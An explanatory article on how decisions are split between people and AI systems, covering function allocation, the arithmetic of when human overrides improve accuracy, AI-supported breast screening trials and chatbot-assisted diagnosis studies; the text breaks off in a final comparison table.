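# Dividing decisions between people and AI systems, and when a person should have the final say

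## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

Many decisions that a person once made alone now also involve an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which is software that classifies, predicts or writes using patterns learned from data. Radiologists read scans alongside such software, judges see computed risk scores before they set bail, and hospital translators correct machine drafts. In each setting, someone has to decide which work goes to the person, which goes to the machine, and who has the final say, meaning the power to determine the outcome after the other party has given its judgement.

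Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the 1950s, at first for air traffic control. They call this function allocation. In early systems, machines did the calculations and routine control, and people made most of the judgments. AI systems now match or beat specialists at some judgments, including parts of medical diagnosis. The usual approach today is for the machine to recommend and a person to decide, and some laws require human oversight of high-stakes uses. How well this works depends on how often the machine makes mistakes and how well people can spot them.

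### Six arrangements for one decision

A family doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy of a patient's mole, which means removing a tissue sample for testing. The clinic has a program that classifies photographs of moles. It could divide the decision between the doctor and the program in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to the mole | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The program recommends "biopsy" or "leave it" for every patient, and the doctor then decides | The doctor, in every case |
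| Triage | The program clears the moles it rates as harmless and passes the others to the doctor | The program for the moles it clears, the doctor for the rest |
| Independent second opinion | The doctor and the program judge separately, and a second doctor settles any disagreement | The second doctor, where the first two judgements differ |
| Machine draft with human correction | The program writes the findings and the referral letter, and the doctor edits and signs them | The doctor, though whatever the doctor leaves alone stands |
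| Human decision with appeal to a machine | The doctor decides, and a patient who objects can ask for the program's verdict, which is binding | The program, but only where someone appeals |
| Full automation | The program books the biopsy or closes the case | The program |

The most common arrangement for expert work is for the AI to advise and a person to decide. A doctor examining a mole, for example, must judge whether to believe the AI's recommendation, which is a different skill from judging the mole. Using the AI as an independent second opinion removes that step. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This takes up the second person's time in many cases. Across the ten datasets studied, between 22% and 49%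 of cases needed a tiebreaker.

A machine draft resembles advice, except that any mistake the doctor misses goes out as the program wrote it, whereas with advice nothing happens until the doctor chooses. In triage, the doctor never sees some of the patients. A simple rule can do the sorting instead of an AI (for example, every patient over 60 goes to the doctor), and the remaining cases may still get some human attention, such as one reader instead of two. Appeal to a machine is most familiar from sport, where an official rules at once and the technology is used only when a player objects.

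### The stages of a decision

The table treats the decision about the mole as a single act. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided decisions into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A machine can then do nearly all of the gathering and none of the choosing. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's earlier scale, from 1978, had ten levels on a single line from manual control to full automation, so more automation could only mean less human control.

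For the mole, gathering means taking the photograph and pulling up the patient's history. Analysis turns these into an estimate, perhaps a 4% chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Then a person or a machine decides whether to do a biopsy, and either one can book it.

Separating the stages makes it easier to see how "a human decides" can be true and still mean little. Suppose the doctor makes the choice for every patient but sees only a cropped picture and the figure of 4%. The doctor controls the third stage, but the program's design has already fixed what counts as evidence and how to weigh it. That leaves the doctor almost no grounds for an override (a decision that departs from the AI's output). In the opposite case, the program chooses and a nurse makes the booking, so a person acts every time without deciding anything. Under triage, the doctor has full authority over the moles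 that reach the consulting room but none over those the program cleared. So a clinic that promises patients a human decision is promising little unless it specifies at which stage and for which patients a person decides.

### Fitts's list and its critics

Research on function allocation began in 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited an 84-page report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. The report included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it in full. Fitts and his nine co-authors credited people with six advantages:

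- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and working flexibly
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time
- reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule
- exercising judgement

They credited the machines of their day with five:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely
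- doing repetitive, routine work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many things at once

Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. The same report set out four possible roles for the air traffic controller, which are close to some of the arrangements above. From most to least automated, they were fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with machine assistance.

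Parts of the list are out of date. It assigned inductive reasoning to people, but machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) surveyed 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries about the list's eleven statements. Overall, respondents thought machines were better at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the list had assigned to people. The survey measured opinion and predates current AI systems by a decade. The 1951 report had warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and Fitts wrote in 1962 that the attempt at a list was "trivial and somewhat misleading".

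Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, raise a deeper objection that would apply even to a list updated every month. They argue that tasks can't be divided as if people and machines were interchangeable, because automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and machines work together. For example, a doctor who checks a program's assessments of moles all day examines fewer patients' skin from scratch, gets less practice, and spends the time on a kind of supervision that medical school didn't teach.

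Lisanne Bainbridge had described part of this problem two decades earlier. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, whom designers leave in charge of abnormal conditions. The 1951 report had similarly urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they fail. It also predicted that a pilot who relied on the autopilot would lose some skill at manual flying, which is now called deskilling. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the comparison between people and machines for encouraging engineers to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

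De Winter and Dodou defend the list by arguing that theories of human-machine teamwork do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and that researchers can hardly test these theories. That is a fair reply, since a clinic that buys the program still has to decide who does what. But the objection does limit what the clinic can learn by testing the doctor and the program separately. Those tests do not show how the doctor will perform with the program's answer on the screen, so the clinic has to measure that in the arrangement it means to use.

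### When a human final say improves accuracy

Three numbers determine whether letting a person override the AI makes decisions more accurate. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's right outputs that the person wrongly changes.

A final decision can turn out right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the person left its output alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the AI was wrong and the person corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Together:

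final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without the person, accuracy is just *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, so a human final say helps only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In a yes-or-no task every override does one or the other, so the condition means that more than half of all overrides have to be right. With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. This doesn't change accuracy, so corrections still have to outnumber right answers lost.

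Suppose the doctor catches half of the program's errors and changes only 3% of its right answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 moles with two versions of the program.

| Per 1,000 moles | Program 90% accurate | Program 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor repairs | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers the doctor spoils | 27 | about 29 |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | about 96.1% |
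| Share of overrides that are right | 65% | 25% |

The doctor behaves identically in both columns but improves the weaker program and harms the stronger one, because the stronger program makes fewer errors for the doctor to catch. The condition can also be written as *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The catch rate has to be more than 9 times the false override rate when the program is 90% accurate, and more than 49 times when it is 98% accurate. With *c* at 50% and *f* at 3%, the doctor stops helping once the program's accuracy passes about 94.3%.

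The same arithmetic gives a reason for triage. If the 98% program flags 50 of the 1,000 moles as uncertain, and 10 of its 20 errors are among them, it is only 80% accurate on that group. A doctor with the same habits who reviews only those 50 corrects 5 errors and introduces about 1, which raises accuracy over all 1,000 from 98% to about 98.4%. This works only if the program's errors are concentrated among the moles it flags.

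### What moves the catch rate and the false override rate

The formula that Berger and colleagues use for advice shows what determines *c* and *f*. They assume that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, and that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer. Then *c* is the person's unaided accuracy multiplied by the rate at which they hold out against wrong advice, and *f* is their unaided error rate multiplied by the rate at which they reject right advice. The doctor in the example might get 80% of moles right alone, hold out against wrong advice 62.5% of the time and reject right advice 15% of the time (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03). Even if this doctor held out against wrong advice every time, their catch rate would be only 80%.

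Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which lowers the catch rate. Under-reliance is the tendency to discount a machine's output when it is right, which raises the false override rate. A clinic cannot fix both problems by telling doctors to be more sceptical or more trusting, because a general change of attitude moves *c* and *f* in the same direction. To raise *c* without raising *f*, doctors have to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they cannot, and the AI is more accurate than they are, accepting more of its advice is the better policy under the model of Berger and colleagues.

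Their ten datasets hold over 41,000 human judgements on skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. These averages imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. In every 100 cases, people corrected about 10 AI errors but rejected about 14 correct AI answers, so on average they would have done slightly better by accepting every AI answer.

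Under-reliance did far more harm in these experiments than accepting wrong advice, but this may not hold in a clinic. In at least two of the experiments, on deepfakes and on rearrest, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. The averages also hide differences, since people with advice beat the AI alone in some of the datasets. Several of the AI systems were simple by current standards, including a linear text classifier from 2019 and a regression model for rearrest.

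The same condition applies to an independent second opinion, but with different numbers. The final answer differs from the AI's only when both doctors disagree with the AI. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the false override rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Final accuracy is 92.8% with the 90% program, a little above the figure for advice, and about 95.4% with the 98% program, a little below it. Real errors are not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' study sided against the AI only 47% of the time, because people and AI tended to go wrong on the same cases. The confirmation tree still beat advice in all ten datasets because it confirmed correct AI answers much more often.

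### Complementarity

Designers usually hope for complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express this as an inequality in which the pair's error over a given set of cases is smaller than both the person's error and the AI's. A pair can meet the override condition and still fail this test. For example, if automation bias limits a doctor who is 95% accurate alone to a catch rate of 50%, the pair in the first column of the table is 92.3% accurate, which is better than the program alone but worse than the doctor alone.

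Ferrario and colleagues describe several limits of the measure. Nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known, so it cannot guide a doctor examining a particular mole. Two poor judges can satisfy it if they are less bad together than either is alone, and it can show a gain across all patients even when one group does worse. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to obtain it.

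### When the two errors have different costs

So far every error has counted the same. With moles they plainly differ, since a missed melanoma can kill and a needless biopsy leaves a small scar. Let *M* be the cost of a missed cancer and *N* the cost of a needless biopsy, and consider only the moles for which the program's output is "leave it". When the doctor changes that to "biopsy", a right override saves *M* and a wrong one costs *N*. With *a*, *c* and *f* measured on these moles alone, the power to override pays if

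(1 − *a*)*cM* > *afN*

The share of overrides that have to be right changes from one half to *N*/(*M* + *N*). If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, one right override in 21 is enough to break even. Suppose the program is right about 98% of the moles it would leave alone, and the doctor has the same habits as before. For every 1,000 such moles, the doctor finds 10 cancers that the program missed and orders about 29 needless biopsies. These overrides lower accuracy by about two percentage points but leave patients much better off.

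A doctor who instead cancels a biopsy that the program recommended saves *N* when right and loses *M* when wrong. If *M* is again 20 times *N*, 20 out of 21 cancellations have to be right to break even. A clinic could therefore reasonably let its doctors add biopsies on their own but have them get a colleague's agreement before cancelling one. The ratio of 20 is a value judgement, and doctors, patients and insurers may each choose a different one.

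Reviews also take the doctor's time. If each review costs *R*, it is worthwhile only if the average gain per mole, (1 − *a*)*cM* − *afN*, exceeds *R*. In the example that gain is about 0.17*N*, so having a doctor check every mole the program would leave alone is worthwhile only if one check costs less than about a sixth as much as a needless biopsy.

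## Breast screening where software sorts the scans and radiologists decide

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers early. The standard method in Europe is double reading, in which two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) each examine every scan. In Germany they work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or a biopsy.

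Nearly all of this work goes into the scans of healthy women. In Sweden, double reading leads to the recall of about 19 in every 1,000 women screened and finds cancer in about 5 of those recalled. It also misses cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening round, are often more aggressive than those found at screening. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, so programmes hope that AI can find more cancers and reduce the amount of reading.

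### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading at four Swedish sites. It randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis covers 105,915 of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

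1. A program called Transpara (version 1.7.0) gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the program also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
4. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For roughly the top 1% of scores, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

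This is a mild form of triage, because a radiologist still read every scan and radiologists made every recall decision. The program determined how many radiologists read each scan. 7.2% of scans scored 10, so about 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer is rare among them, and to look harder at high-scoring scans, where it is more common. Designers usually try to prevent automation bias, but Hernström and colleagues tried to use it.

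Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
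| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

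Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

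The result does not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the same confidence interval is compatible with 35% fewer and with 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. A press text from The Lancet, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless described a 12% reduction as a finding of the trial. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by contrast, an expert panel noted that this reduction was not statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present those differences as descriptive only.

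The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

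Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Apart from chance, the likely explanation is that the other group had cancers nobody had found yet. Some of these will appear at later screening rounds, and women in the AI group with similar cancers may have benefited from earlier detection. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

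The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were confined to the place where they began. About half of those 23 were high-grade and none was of the lowest grade, which is evidence against much overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 found with the software and 67 without it. Results from the next screening round should help settle the question, because detecting cancers earlier now should leave fewer to find then.

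The investigators list several limits. The trial took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It did not record race or ethnicity. Swedish programmes also already recall few women. The radiologists' experience matters because a programme that moves to one reader depends more on that reader's skill.

### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use the AI

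*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement in Germany. The study, called PRAIM, followed about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read each scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support for that scan. If at least one of them used it, the scan counted in the AI group.

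The program, Vara MG, tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the worklist and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these suspicious scans without help. If the radiologist called one clear, the program showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist could accept or reject.

The adjusted cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but that difference could be due to chance.

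The adjustment had to make a large correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer, and some read the tagged scans with the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, a gain of only about 8%, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

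Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that had a similar chance of landing in either group. They estimated that chance from who the two readers were and whether the program had tagged the scan as normal. The method cannot correct for factors missing from the records, such as how difficult a scan looked or how tired the radiologist was. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero they expected. But the range was −9.9% to 11.6%, so there could still be a fair amount of bias. The authors' affiliations include the software company Vara.

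PRAIM had no data on interval cancers either, and more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI on whether AI helps women. But it shows that radiologists at 12 ordinary sites, using five makes of machine, could work with a different program from MASAI's without obviously worse results.

### When advice did not help

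In both breast studies, radiologists read the images before seeing what the program had marked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead tested AI predictions given simply as advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI, CheXpert, is an academic model from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each condition.

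In the experiment, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some judged the same patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier answers. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

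The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so good use of the AI's advice could have improved on either source alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

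The average effect combined gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped when radiologists were unsure, but did harm when radiologists were already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

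log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving it too little weight relative to their own reading (*b* < *d*). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

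Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of disease at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI's output is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If this were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the AI has largely responded to the same patch, so its output should raise the odds only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and gets 67%, which is still too high.

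In the model, a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes the decision, it improves it. A radiologist who counts shared evidence twice can adjust too far, and the advice can then turn a good decision into a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

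That conclusion applies to their setting, and other radiologists have done better with advice. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study of lung scans at three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made 7. The MASAI radiologists also received advice, through the scores and marks, and unlike those in the chest X-ray experiment, they could learn whether the women they recalled had cancer. The gain in detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% over the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest this rise may reflect learning. But MASAI had no group with triage but without marks, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

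### How often radiologists were right to overrule the AI

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study that seems to directly support giving people the final say, though it looked at pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, rather than breast screening. Across more than 32,000 scans, radiologists overrode an AI from the company Aidoc in about 2% of cases. They were right in 88.7% of those disagreements, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy.

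Earlier conference figures were less favourable. According to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, radiologists were right in 545 disagreements (77%) and the AI in 163 (23%). These 708 cases made up 2.18% of the total, which implies about 32,500 scans, consistent with the study that the World Economic Forum cites. Both sets of figures meet the override condition, since far more than half of the overrides were right.

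The average combines two kinds of override that differed in accuracy. According to AuntMinnie, when radiologists rejected a clot that the AI had reported, the AI was right 37% of the time. A missed clot can kill, so these overrides may have done more harm than good even though most were correct. When radiologists found a clot that the AI had not reported, they were right about 85% of the time.

The study also provides little evidence about the share of clots caught. Specialists reviewed the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so their review would not have included a clot that both missed. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists who had seen the AI's output may therefore be too high.

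Radiologists are not always more accurate than AI. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* compared radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients with an AI's output for the same scans. The radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. The AI also raised fewer false alarms. Because these were two separate sets of answers, the comparison doesn't measure how accurate radiologists are when they override the AI. A radiologist who disagrees after seeing the AI's output has usually had a reason to look again, so overrides could be more reliable than ordinary disagreements.

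Radiologists' willingness to override AI can also change quickly. Zentefis (2026) tracked over 100,000 lung scans and nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when it was right or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

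### Which readings a programme could give up

Programmes can best justify dropping the second reading of low-risk scans. MASAI removed it for about 92% of women in the AI group, and the radiologists found more cancers overall. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, instead replaced one of the two readers with an AI for every scan. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one human reader with AI found 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer recalls than two human readers.

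The decision to recall is harder to hand over to software. If the clinics in MASAI had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled 3,800 women, whereas radiologists recalled only 1,110 across all scores. Among the 655 women with the highest scores, radiologists recalled only 39%, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say. The radiologists clearly prevented many needless recalls, but how well they chose depends on how many of the roughly 400 highest-scoring women they didn't recall had cancer.

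Radiologists in PRAIM saw 2,233 of the program's safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had flagged real cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out through two to three years of follow-up.

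A programme could go further and let the software clear the lowest-risk scans without anyone reading them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Compared with standard double reading, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Reading a tagged scan took 39 seconds on average, so reading all 154,891 once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

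Those 20 cancers may understate what careful readers would find. Radiologists who did not use the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans with the same tag, nearly twice the rate of those who did. The tag may have made radiologists using the viewer less careful, or they may have moved odd-looking scans to their usual software before reading them. There were too few cancers to be sure.

Gommers said that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals, because its method still needs at least one radiologist to read every scan. To justify removing the last radiologist, a programme would have to choose some low-risk scans at random, leave them unread by radiologists, and count the interval cancers that follow. It would also have to watch for a loss of skill like the one reported among endoscopists, since its radiologists would read far fewer normal scans. And it would have to decide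 how many recalls and hours of radiologists' time it would accept to find one more cancer.

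## Diagnosis by doctors, by doctors with a chatbot, and by the chatbot alone

The software in breast screening looks for one disease in one kind of image. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can respond to questions about almost any patient because it runs on a large language model, a type of AI that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers usually test its medical skill with vignettes, written summaries of a patient's symptoms, history, examination and test results. This lets them give the same case to a doctor, a doctor with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone.

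### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 doctors in the United States to two groups. Both could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and one could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases were previously unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

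For each vignette, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps such as tests. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored it out of 19:

- 1 point for each plausible diagnosis (3 in total)
- up to 2 points per diagnosis for the findings that support it, and up to 2 for the findings against it (12 in total)
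- up to 2 points for the final diagnosis, with 1 point for an answer that was plausible or not specific enough
- up to 2 points for the next steps

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to the chatbot made no clear difference. The researchers also gave each vignette to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. Its estimated lead over the doctors without a chatbot was 16 points, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 because there were few cases.

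### Why access to the chatbot helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the results depended a lot on how people questioned the chatbot. For the chatbot-alone test, they refined a detailed prompt and entered it with the whole vignette. The doctors received no training, and 58% had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. More frequent users gained more from the chatbot (5 points, compared with roughly zero for the others), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

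Some doctors may also have read a good answer from the chatbot and kept their own. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of under-reliance among radiologists reading chest X-rays. The scores can't show how often it happened here.

The rubric probably favoured the chatbot. Fifteen of the 19 points were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and a chatbot can write a thorough list in seconds. A doctor who spends nine minutes on a case might leave out an obvious finding without having misjudged the patient. The gap between 92% and 74% is therefore a difference in rubric scores, not in how many diagnoses were correct. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being at least partly right were 1.9 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for those without it, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.0. The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 gave a valuable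 improvement or none at all.

### Letting the doctor and the AI judge separately

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to remove the problem of prompting by giving GPT-4 standing instructions, so the doctors only had to paste in the case. Their 70 doctors worked on the same six vignettes in the winter of 2024–25, and the graders used the same rubric. Doctors in the "AI first" group read the chatbot's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. Doctors in the "AI second" group wrote their answers first, pasted them in with the vignette, read the chatbot's assessment, and then kept or revised their answers.

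In both groups, the chatbot could then produce a synthesis, a table that listed the candidate diagnoses, showed whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, and gave a short critique of each. The doctors could question the chatbot about any of it before submitting a final answer.

Doctors averaged 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, which Everett and colleagues round to 90% in their summary. The two orders did not differ significantly, and doctors with the AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone. So the doctors closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but they did not achieve complementarity.

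The 75% figure is the score of the AI-second doctors' own first answers, not of a separate group, so some of their rise from 75% to 82% could come from simply looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the better results, but the doctors in their trial were also more used to chatbots. About 67% used one more than once a month, compared with 42% in the earlier trial.

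Most of the changes the AI-second doctors made were improvements. On the 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first doctors scored about 9 percentage points higher still on this part of the rubric.

One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was not fully independent. Everett and colleagues had told the chatbot to ignore the doctor's answers in its own assessment. But in a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and only 3% of the time in the AI-first group. A chatbot that repeats the doctor's mistakes is a poor check on them, so a hospital could have it assess the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

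The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists two other trials that compared all three arrangements. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors difficult published cases and counted how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten on a list. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, which includes choosing tests and treatments.

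| Trial | AI | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Diagnosis, 6 vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
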